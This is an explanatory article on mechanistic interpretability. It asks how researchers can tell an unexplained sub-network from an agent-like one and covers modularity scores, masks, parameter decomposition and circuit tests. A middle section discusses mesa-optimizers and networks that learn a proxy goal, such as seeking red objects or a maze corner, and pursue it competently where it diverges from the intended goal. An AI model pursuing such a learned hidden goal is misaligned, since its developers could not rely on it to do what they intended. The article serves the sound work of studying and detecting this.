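# Distinguishing opaque sub-networks from agent-like subsystems in trained neural networks

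## What is the difference between an unexplained part and an agent-like part?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by a training procedure rather than from instructions a person wrote. A developer chooses the network's structure and a measure of good performance, and the procedure adjusts the numbers until the network scores well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers can do this without understanding the resulting mechanisms, and almost always do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms after training. Researchers often discover that a part of a network matters well before they discover what it does. At that stage, a part that nobody has explained yet and a part that pursues its own goals can look much the same.

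A hypothetical network plays a maze game. It takes in a picture of the maze, outputs a move, and usually reaches the exit. Researchers single out a set of units inside it, component S. When they remove S, the network wanders and never reaches the exit. Nobody can say how S works, and at least four hypotheses fit these observations.

- S is a table of memorised moves. For each position that came up in training, S stores a move that worked. Nothing in S stands for the exit or for a route.
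- S is a map of distances. It gives every square a number, the count of steps from there to the exit, and other parts of the network choose the neighbouring square with the lowest number.
- S is a planner. It lays out several routes, compares them and passes on the best one. The destination comes from elsewhere in the network.
- S is a subsystem with a goal of its own. It contains a target, say the top-right corner, and selects moves because they lead there. In training the exit always lay in that corner, so the difference never showed.

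The two findings, that removing S breaks the network and that nobody can explain S, are about what one would expect under any of the four. Write E for the pair of findings and H₁ and H₄ for the first and fourth hypotheses. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H_4 \mid E)}{P(H_1 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_4)}{P(E \mid H_1)} \times \frac{P(H_4)}{P(H_1)}$$

and if the middle ratio is close to 1, the odds after the discovery are the odds from before it.

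Researchers could get more evidence by moving the exit and blocking the usual path. A memorised table would keep producing the old moves and run the network into the new wall. A distance map or a planner would lead to the new exit. A subsystem that aims at the corner would find a way round the wall and end up in the corner. A distance map that training had anchored to the corner would do the same, so behaviour alone may not distinguish the two, and researchers have to examine the network's internals.

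### Parts of a network and ways to interfere with them

Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay fixed when the network runs. Activations are the numbers the network computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change with the input. A unit, or neuron, produces one activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Networks that process images group their activations into channels, each of which is a grid of values laid over the image. Language models contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

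Single neurons are poor units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often work with directions in activation space. If a layer has n units, its activations on one input form a point a in an n-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector v in that space. The dot product v · a measures how strongly the pattern v is present, even when no single neuron represents it.

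A sub-network is any chosen subset of a network's components or weights, whether or not it does anything as a unit. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers claim carries out one task, and that claim needs its own tests. Component S is a sub-network by definition, but calling it "the route-finding circuit" would be a hypothesis about what it does.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. It can show that information is present, but not whether the network uses it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They tried to change the network's next move by editing its internal record of where the player would go. Edits along the direction that an earlier probe had found succeeded in 20.7% of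 attempts, compared with 53.2% for edits to channels that the team had picked out by inspection. They attribute the difference to the probe having put some of its weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Ablation, which the researchers used on S, removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored values of 59 channels that they believed held the plan, and the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased a random 37 of the 59 plan channels, and the rate still dropped by 41.3%. Such a result shows that the erased channels are important, but it is weak evidence about what they do, because removing any part the network depends on can lower the solve rate, whatever that part's function.

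Activation patching is more informative. Researchers record a component's activations on one input and insert them while the network processes another. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a network of 3.5 million weights that moves through mazes towards a piece of cheese. About halfway through the network, they found eleven channels, out of 128, whose values peaked where the cheese was. In 200 mazes, they examined the fork where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner, the region where the cheese had always been in training. Patching in the eleven channels from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases. Patching from a different maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. So the channels affect behaviour mostly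 through the location of the cheese, though something else in them also has some effect.

Steering means pushing activations towards values the researcher picks, often by adding a direction to them. Mini and colleagues set a single activation, one of 32,768 at that point in the network, to +5.5, and the network often headed for the matching region of the maze. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, and the team took this as evidence that the network had other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not identified.

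These eleven channels are a close real-world counterpart to component S, and Mini and colleagues describe them as representations of a goal. A component can represent a network's goal without having a goal itself, just as a shopping list can represent somebody's goal of buying milk. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the vehicle of a representation, the internal item that carries information, from its content, the outside condition that it stands for. Here the vehicle is a pattern in some channels and the content is a location.

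### Explained or not, agent-like or not

"Opaque" is a term from the philosophy of computer simulation. Paul Humphreys, who introduced it there, calls a process opaque to a person at a time when that person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter to its result. He also has a stricter notion, essential opacity, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, 2026) 

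discusses: given the kind of being the person is, he or she could not know all those elements. Both definitions mention a knower. Change the knower and the same process may stop being opaque. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, give the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, which is a black box to people without access to the proprietary details.

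A part of a network can also go from unexplained to explained over time without changing. Sharkey and colleagues recount how a small network learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Explaining the method did not change the network's weights, so it did not change whether the network was an agent.

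Alvarado (2021) argues instead, in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people who study them. If he is right, "opaque" partly describes the method itself. Opacity would still be distinct from agency, because ordinary computer simulations, which are not agents, would also be opaque in this way.

"Agent-like" describes a component that meets some stated criterion of agency. Proposed criteria range from trying to fulfil a set of goals to far more demanding conditions. An agent-like component can be explained or unexplained, and so can one that isn't agent-like, which gives four possible combinations.

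Parts that are explained and not agent-like are the easiest to find. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks to cross a grid, with a penalty on long connections between units. Separate groups of units formed for the different axes of movement, and the team checked what each group did by altering its weights. A group that handles left and right has a function, but there is no reason to credit it with an aim. The search routine of a hand-written chess engine is explained and, at least on a modest criterion, agent-like. A programmer can read every line of it, and it searches for moves that lead towards checkmate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) places the chess engine between a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, and a human being, who chooses and revises goals.

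| | Not agent-like | Agent-like |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | The units for one axis of movement in the grid networks of Soligo and colleagues | The search routine of a hand-written chess engine |
| Unexplained | Component S, if it is a memorised table that nobody has decoded | Component S, if it has a goal of its own; outside machine learning, a human being |

The bottom row has to rely on stipulation for S, because nobody can confidently classify an unexplained component without evidence from another source. We have such evidence for people, whose conduct showed them to be agents long before anyone had a theory of the brain.

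Being unable to explain a sub-network S does not show that S has its own aims, because nearly every part of a trained network is opaque. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) notes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time. Doboszewski and Elder argue that simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy are also opaque. Nobody thinks the simulated gas has aims. Understanding the training procedure does not help much either. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes that procedure, which students code as an exercise, from the trained network, whose workings nobody can survey.

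A failed search is some evidence against whatever the search would have found. If researchers examined S with tools that reliably expose memorised tables and found none, a memorised table becomes less likely. Every explanation those tools would miss becomes more likely, including a tangled distance map or a set of overlapping rules of thumb, but the failed search doesn't favour agency over these other explanations.

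The reverse mistake is to conclude that S is not an agent because we have explained how it works. For example, someone might decode S, find routes that compete until one wins, and conclude that S is "only" multiplication and addition. *Math for AI safety* mentions a similar old objection, that software cannot have goals and that any goal belongs to the human operator. But if finding a mechanism were enough to rule out agency, a complete neuroscience would show that people are not agents. The content of the explanation matters. Explaining S as a lookup table would be good evidence against agency, while explaining it as a planner might be evidence for it. Taufeeque and colleagues partly explain how their Sokoban network plans, and conclude from this that it is an agentic "mesa-optimizer".

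### Mesa-optimizers, and why the difference matters

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because it runs no search; the person who designed it was the optimizer. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"), and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective. No one specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training.

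Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the earlier term "optimization daemons", partly because it sounded anthropomorphic. They also warn that a mesa-optimizer is a whole network that carries out an optimization process, not a subagent that has emerged inside one. By their definition, if component S were a planner, the mesa-optimizer would be the network containing S rather than S itself. Classifying the network as a mesa-optimizer does not settle whether a part of it can be an agent in its own right.

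Their paper does bear on how likely the hypotheses about S were to begin with. A purely tabular model, they note, can never be a mesa-optimizer. To show when training might favour search over stored answers, they offer a toy model. An environment has N different instances, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend a total amount P of "optimization power", measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The trained network spends x bits at run time on each instance, and building a network able to do so costs training f(x) bits. Each instance then receives

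$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As N grows, the first term shrinks because training has to spread its effort over more cases, while the second does not. A network trained on thousands of mazes therefore benefits more from computing a solution to each maze than a network trained on one, which could use a lookup table. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications, and a distance map computed anew for each maze would work as well as a planner here. Still, the researchers would learn more about S from how varied the training mazes were than from their inability to explain it.

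Another of their examples shows why the difference matters in practice. A network learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score throughout training. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, a network that had learned to seek red things would navigate competently to the wrong object. A memorised table would more likely fail in an unfamiliar maze, and ordinary testing on unfamiliar mazes would expose it. A planner that serves a learned goal may stay skilled in new situations without pursuing the intended goal, so its developers need to find out what the learned goal is. If S had a goal of its own, they would also have to ask whether S and the rest of the network could work toward conflicting outcomes.

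*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) formally models a single network as a collection of interacting subagents whose utilities combine. The framework applies to any classifier-like network with a standard final layer, which includes the vast majority of models in use, so being able to describe a network this way is not evidence that it contains agents.

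Other writers ask whether a part of a network, S, could have interests, so that removing it might be bad for S as well as for the network's score. It is hard to see how a table or a map could have interests. If S has a goal, the answer depends on what having interests requires besides a goal.

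## When does a part of a network count as a module?

Calling component S a module means claiming that it is separable from the rest of the maze network and does an identifiable job. The network could not reach the exit without S. But if it also started walking into walls, S might be involved in everything the network does rather than being a separate part.

Researchers use "module" in at least three ways:

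- A structural module has dense connections among its own units and sparse connections to the rest of the network.
- A functional module does one job, and the network can reuse it wherever that job comes up.
- A causal module is a part that researchers can change or remove without disturbing what the rest of the network does.

Part of a network can be reusable, separately breakable, or sparsely connected to the rest without being all three. For example, a network that computes two sums, a + b and c + d, might use one adder for both. The adder is then reused, but damaging it ruins both sums. If each sum has its own adder, researchers can break one and keep the other, but the network has learned the same job twice and reuses nothing. In either case, the adding units might be densely connected to units that do something else.

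Cognitive scientists have often treated the causal meaning as the main one. *Allocating structure to function* describes separate modifiability as a central part of "massive modularity", the view that the mind consists of many mechanisms that evolved for particular jobs. On that view, the mechanisms became specialised because evolution could alter them separately.

### Dense connections inside, sparse connections outside

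The usual structural measure treats a network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as connections. Given some division of the nodes into clusters, the modularity score is

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here m is the number of connections in the whole graph, L_c is the number entirely inside cluster c, and d_c is the total degree of the nodes in c, where a node's degree is its number of connections. The first term is the share of connections that fall inside the cluster. The second is roughly the share that would fall there if every node kept its degree but the connections were random.

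For example, two triangles joined by one edge have seven edges in total, so m = 7. If each triangle is a cluster, then L_c = 3 and d_c = 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 for both, and Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. If all six nodes form one cluster, then L_c = 7 and d_c = 14, so Q = 1 − 1 = 0. For a neural network, researchers usually replace the counts with sums of weight magnitudes. A large weight then counts as a strong connection even if another connection cancels its effect.

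Much of the early work on trained networks used a related score, the normalised cut. It adds up the share of each cluster's connection strength that leads outside the cluster, so a lower score means cleaner clusters. (For the two triangles it is 1/7 + 1/7.) *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compared trained image classifiers that had been pruned, meaning that many of their weights had been removed, with 320 copies whose weights had been shuffled. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing had a lower cut than every one of their shuffles, as did about two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits. Of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only one had a lower cut than all its shuffles, and five had a higher cut than all of theirs. Even the networks that were more clusterable than their shuffles were "still rather monolithic in an absolute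 sense". Filan, Casper and colleagues later found in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) that large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffles.

Training often produces some clustering, but this doesn't show that the clusters do anything in particular. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) compared clusters with random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer, measuring how much accuracy dropped when a group was removed and how consistently its neurons responded to the same input features. Some but not all of the clusters were important and coherent by these measures.

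In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built the modular structure into their network, which had two groups of 100 units. Each group received its own handwritten digit. The task was to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. The natural division of labour is for each group to recognise its own digit and pass the other group only whether it is odd or even. They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that existed. For two equal groups, Q is (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), which can't exceed 0.5.

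At Q = 0.35, almost the same score as the two triangles, the groups showed little or no specialisation. That score corresponds to about 18% of the possible cross-connections. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the connections in place. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, got a similar result with smaller groups. They also found that groups failed to specialise when the two digits were strongly correlated, because knowing one digit then helps a lot in predicting the other. When both groups saw both digits, specialisation depended mainly on size, and appeared once a single group was too small to handle both. These are toy networks, but they show that a fairly high Q score doesn't establish a division of labour. The score is better used to pick candidates for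 other tests.

### Masks, and whether they find functions or create them

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for functional modules among individual weights. They regarded units as something like wires, which different computations can share even when they use separate weights. They freeze the weights of a trained network, choose a subtask, and give every weight a probability of staying in the network, initially 0.9. They then train only these probabilities so that the network does well on the subtask, with a penalty that favours dropping weights. At the end, each weight is either kept unchanged or removed. The method does not rescale weights, because that might change the function instead of isolating it.

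The researchers tested whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when a function recurs. To test the first, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, which suggests some specialisation.

The team tested for reuse with networks that computed two sums, a + b and c + d. One adder would have been enough for both, but the networks seem to have learned addition twice. The masks for the two sums had few weights in common. The team then inverted the mask for the first sum, removing every weight that mask had kept. A feedforward network, in which information runs only from input to output, still got 94% of the second sums right, against 20% of the first. An LSTM, which processes its input over several steps, got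 100% of the second sums right and 2% of the first.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the difficulty. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring it numbers from different places in the same format and send the results to different places. In a standard network, the weights that move information also transform it, and weights that move it unchanged seem hard to learn.

They drew a stronger conclusion from SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into moves. They trained networks on the full range of commands, then trained masks on a restricted set in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the final-layer weights for the jump output, and the masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations. They inferred that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations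 instead of a general rule. That may be right, but the method removes any weight that the restricted commands don't need, so it could also reduce a general rule to a special case.

A more basic worry is that a flexible mask could create a function rather than reveal one, much as crossing out letters on a page of random text could leave a sentence that nobody wrote. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) trained masks on networks with fixed random weights. According to *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), this method reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and an improved method matched the performance of a dense network. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) used such masks to learn thousands of tasks in sequence. It would be odd to say that a random network contained modules for all those tasks before anyone trained the masks.

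As a control, Béna and Goodman (2021) trained the same masks on untrained networks, and the masks performed substantially better on trained ones. The inverted-mask result of Csordás and colleagues is also hard to attribute to mask training, because they trained the mask only on the first sum and the leftover weights still computed the second. The SCAN result has no comparable check.

### Changing one part and sparing another

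To find causally separate parts, neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. The two-way pattern matters because one ability may just be more fragile, in which case almost any damage would impair it first.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied the test to recurrent networks that had learned eleven cognitive tasks. Two of the tasks were responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks with one kind of unit, 74% of units specialised in one of these two tasks, and removing the specialised units gave a clear double dissociation. In networks with another kind of unit (tanh, which levels off at both high and low inputs), only 30% specialised, and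 removing them did so much collateral damage that the index of double dissociation was 0.00.

They then looked for modules among directions in activation space, which can involve every unit. They learned a rotation of the space, set one group of the new coordinates to zero at every time step, and rotated back. The index for the tanh networks rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when they allowed more general linear transformations. The two tasks were therefore partly separable. A search for specialised units would have missed this, and any graph whose nodes are single units could miss it for the same reason.

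Saha and colleagues report a similar separation in pretrained models, between content and style in images and between syntax and meaning in sentences. Most of their evidence comes from checking whether an input's nearest neighbours in each subspace share the property that subspace is supposed to capture. This is good evidence that the network stores the two kinds of information separately, but weaker evidence that removing either would leave the network's use of the other intact.

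Soligo and colleagues tried to get all three kinds of modularity to coincide in their grid-crossing networks. Their penalty on long connections was logarithmic, so two small weights were penalised more than one weight of twice the size. During training they also swapped units' positions when a swap lowered the total penalty. To find the modules, they started from the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between clusters to raise Q. It worked poorly for input units, which connect to much of the next layer, so they left those units out at first and assigned them afterwards. They then merged neighbouring clusters whenever this improved a score that combined how much connection weight stayed inside each module with how well the modules matched groups of units that were active together. Merging raised the first measure by 16.8% and the second by 33.7% on average.

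The agreement between the modules' structure, their function and the effects of altering their weights is encouraging. But the training that produced it also moderately lowered scores on the tasks, and the result doesn't show that ordinary networks divide up so neatly. In one task, the network had to go to the correct one of two keys. The modules for both axes of movement kept using the input that identified the correct key, however strong the penalty was.

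### Cutting up the weights themselves

Units, attention heads and layers are all divisions that come from a network's design, and its computations need not respect them. Parameter decomposition looks for a division in the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each matrix of weights as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents:

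$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent measures how strongly the pattern v_c is present in the incoming activations and adds the pattern u_c to the output in proportion. Either pattern can spread over many units.

The method also assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at every position in a text. If g = 0, researchers should be able to remove the subcomponent there, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. If g = 1, it has to stay. A separate network learns to predict these values, under a penalty that keeps them low. To check them, the method multiplies each subcomponent by some number between g and 1 and compares the output with the original model's. It tries both random numbers and the results of a search for the combination that changes the output most.

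The method checks so many combinations because parts can cancel out. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both should count as important. The requirement also partly answers the worry about masks, because the important subcomponents have to work whether the others are off, on or somewhere in between, while a masked random network only has to work with all its other weights at exactly zero.

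Bushnaq and colleagues divided 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever really used. On average, 205 of them, or 2.1% of those in use, had any causal importance at a given position. When the team repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use hardly changed. This suggests that the method doesn't simply produce more parts whenever more are allowed.

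The reconstruction is imperfect, however. The original model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) was 2.71. The error was 2.72 with all subcomponents and 2.94 with only those of non-zero importance. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute. The decomposition withstood about 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations but failed by 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but these figures make it hard to treat the subcomponents as a full account of the model.

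Many of the subcomponents have recognisable jobs. One responds to forms of the verb "to be". Another helps direct attention to the words just before the current one, across several attention heads at once. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent words, whereas removing other subcomponents of the same kind had little effect. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, so even this finer division didn't always isolate a single job. A different decomposition might also result in different boundaries.

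Decomposing a whole model this way takes a great deal of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only what the model needs to process a chosen set of inputs and leave everything else in one large catch-all component. They extracted a smaller model from the same kind of four-layer model. The smaller model handles only CSS, the language for styling web pages, and extracting it took about 7% of the computation used for the published decomposition. They also removed and rewired memorised sequences of text in a twelve-layer model, with negligible effects on how it handled other inputs.

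### Modules that are not agents, and agents that are not modules

A memorised sequence that researchers can remove cleanly is a good example of a causal module, and it is close to being a table. The subcomponent for "to be" is more like a filter. A planner could also be a module. If S had sparse connections to the rest of the maze network, did one job, and could be removed without affecting how the network avoids walls, it would pass all the tests above. It could still be either a table of moves or a planner with its own target. The tests locate a computation and show what depends on it, but they would bear on agency only if combined with evidence about how S selects moves.

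An agent-like process could also span several modules. Suppose one module in the maze network stores the target, another predicts where each move would lead, and a third compares the predictions with the target. Researchers might be able to alter each module separately. No single module would select moves because they lead to the target, but the three together would. In a simpler example, Soligo and colleagues trained networks to reach a key. Each module handled movement along one axis, so reaching the correct key took both. A search for agent-like subsystems therefore has to consider combinations of modules as well as individual ones.

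## How is the claim that a sub-network does a particular job tested?

The language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues attributed this behavior to a circuit inside the model, which other researchers now call the indirect-object circuit. To test whether the circuit does this job, researchers need inputs, a score, a way to switch off the rest of the model, and something to compare the result with.

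### From a label to a score

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as a set of inputs with correct answers, plus a score. For the indirect-object task, the score is the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". (A logit is the raw number a model gives a possible next word before it converts these numbers into probabilities.) For another well-known circuit, "greater-than", the inputs are sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". The score is the probability the model gives to endings that make sense, such as 85, minus the probability of endings that don't, such as 20.

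The test data limits how broadly a circuit's job can be described. A circuit that scores well on one kind of sentence about years compares years in that kind of sentence. Showing that the same parts compare prices or ages would require other data.

Researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers (which process each position in the text separately), and an edge carries one node's output to another. A circuit is a set of edges that connects the input to the output. To run a circuit by itself, researchers have to replace the values that the other edges normally carry.

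The simplest option is to set the activations outside the circuit to zero. The circuit then has to do everything itself, and the network may end up in a state unlike any it encountered in training. Another option is to replace those activations with ones from a run on a corrupted input, here with 1901 in place of 1973. The rest of the model then still represents a war and a span of years, but only the circuit carries the information that the answer has to exceed 73. A good score shows that the circuit supplies this information while the rest of the model provides the context.

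Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, prefer to set activations outside the circuit to zero, because patched activations often keep traces of the original input. They report that well-known circuits, which earlier researchers had found by patching, perform close to chance under this test. This is evidence against the claim that these circuits can do their tasks alone, and weaker evidence against the more modest claim that they carry the information that decides the answer.

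### Faithful, complete and minimal

Yu and colleagues trace three criteria for a good circuit to the work of Wang's team.

A circuit is faithful if, when run alone, it behaves like the full model on the task. Shi and colleagues measure this by the average squared difference between the two scores,

$$F(M, C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(s(M(x), y) - s(C(x), y)\big)^2\right]$$

where M is the model, C the circuit, x an input, y its correct answer and s the score. Lower values are better. A circuit that did well on inputs where the model does badly would be less faithful, because the aim is to explain the model, mistakes included. Yu and colleagues measure accuracy on the task instead, which would count the same difference as an improvement.

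A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. In Wang's version of the test, researchers remove the same parts from both the circuit and the full model and check that the two still perform alike. This should hold for every possible subset of the circuit's parts, but there are far too many to try, so researchers sample some. Yu and colleagues use a simpler check. They remove the whole circuit and see whether the model's performance falls to chance.

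A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing it could do without.

An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how a circuit can be faithful and minimal without being complete. A network receives X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. With B set to zero, A still gives the right output every time, so the circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. It is also minimal, since A is its only node. But it is not complete, because if researchers remove A from the full network, B keeps the output correct. The paper points out that large networks often have backups like this, so removing an important component may change very little.

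### Shi and colleagues' tests on six circuits

In an ordinary hypothesis test, researchers reject a null hypothesis when the data would be very unlikely if it were true. Shi and colleagues devised three strict tests in which the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal.

**Equivalence.** If the circuit is as good as the model, each should outscore the other about half the time. Writing Δ for the circuit's score minus the model's on a random input, the null hypothesis is

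$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$$

With ε = 0.1, the circuit has to come out ahead on between 40% and 60% of inputs.

The independence test checks whether a circuit contains everything relevant to the task. If it does, the rest of the model should carry no information about the task. The null hypothesis is therefore that the scores of the model without the circuit are statistically independent of the full model's scores. Shi and colleagues measure how strongly the two sets of scores depend on each other, then shuffle the pairings many times to see how much dependence arises by chance.

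**Minimality** requires that removing any edge from the circuit makes a noticeable difference. To decide what is noticeable, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, assume that it is useless, and measure the effect of removing one of its edges. The null hypothesis for a real edge is that removing it matters more than removing at least 90% of these random edges. The circuit fails if they can reject this for even one edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested.

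The tests covered two hand-built circuits and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. The hand-built ones were made with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so the true circuit is known. One reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of its symbols that are "x". Two of the discovered circuits, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, are in GPT-2 small. The other two are in much smaller models. The induction circuit continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, as in completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

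| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs on which the circuit outscores the model) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Met by construction | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |

The hand-built circuits perform identically to their models, so the equivalence test had nothing to compare. The docstring circuit passed only the minimality test, and that result is doubtful. The paper's main text counts the circuit as minimal, but an appendix counts it as failing and reports that fewer than half of its edges stood out from the random ones.

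A pass is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and a circuit passes whenever the data are too limited to reject that. By Shi and colleagues' formula, a circuit that outscored its model on 2 of 8 inputs would pass the equivalence test, with a p-value of about 0.37, but one that outscored it on 50 of 200 would clearly fail. The induction circuit, the only discovered circuit to pass the independence test, had a dataset of 40 sequences of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

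The failures are more informative, but they don't show that the circuits are arbitrary. Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones assembled from complete paths through the model. In this comparison the null hypothesis is, as usual, that the circuit is nothing special. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the model's size. The induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits 30% of the model's size. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

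These circuits also contained unnecessary parts. The team removed about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. So the labels seem to be on roughly the right parts of the network, but the circuits' boundaries include too much in some places and too little in others.

Removal alone can be a misleading test, because the result can depend on what replaces the removed activations. In one study, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit had a larger effect than removing the entire model when the replacements were activations from corrupted inputs, but not when they were zeros.

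### Keeping an edge or keeping everything a component sends

An attention head may send its output to dozens of later components, while a circuit includes only one of those connections, or edges. Researchers can test the circuit by keeping only that edge or by keeping all of the head's outgoing edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls these edge-level and source-level evaluation, and reports that most circuit studies use some version of source-level evaluation. It found that source-level evaluation raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Researchers who report a circuit with 3% of a model's edges but test it at source level are testing a much larger circuit.

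In the copying task, a model is given five words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and has to produce the target. The experiment used five models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The words came from four frequency bands, based on the training data, plus a mixed control. An automated search deleted each edge whose removal hardly changed the model's output. Three runs for each model and word set gave 75 circuits.

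The circuits passed the usual checks. Without its circuit, a model's accuracy fell to zero in 69 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six. Every circuit also outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of edges. This test is easier to pass than a comparison with Shi and colleagues' random paths, because edges picked independently may not connect the input to the output.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the circuits found with each band of word frequency were specialised for that band, and found little sign that they were. They took the edges common to all conditions, added the edges that appeared only for one band, and measured the improvement on every band. Specialised additions should mainly have helped their own band, but the average improvement on the other bands was 81% as large in the smallest model and 97% as large in the largest. Two other results could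 have suggested that some of these were "circuits for copying rare words". Circuits from different bands shared fewer edges than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words also got 92% of the more common words right, while circuits found with more common words got only 72% of the rarer ones right. The circuits from rarer words did better on the other bands mostly because they were bigger.

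The team calls this phantom specialisation. They also checked that their methods could detect real specialisation by testing them on small transformers trained to copy from the prompt under one cue and answer from memory under another. Direct ablations had shown that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the methods found the difference in all six. The negative result for word frequency is therefore probably not due to insensitive methods, although the team could have missed very small effects or specialisation at particular positions in the text. A circuit can work on rare words without being specialised for them, so a label that mentions a kind of input needs this sort of comparison.

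### What researchers can prove about a circuit

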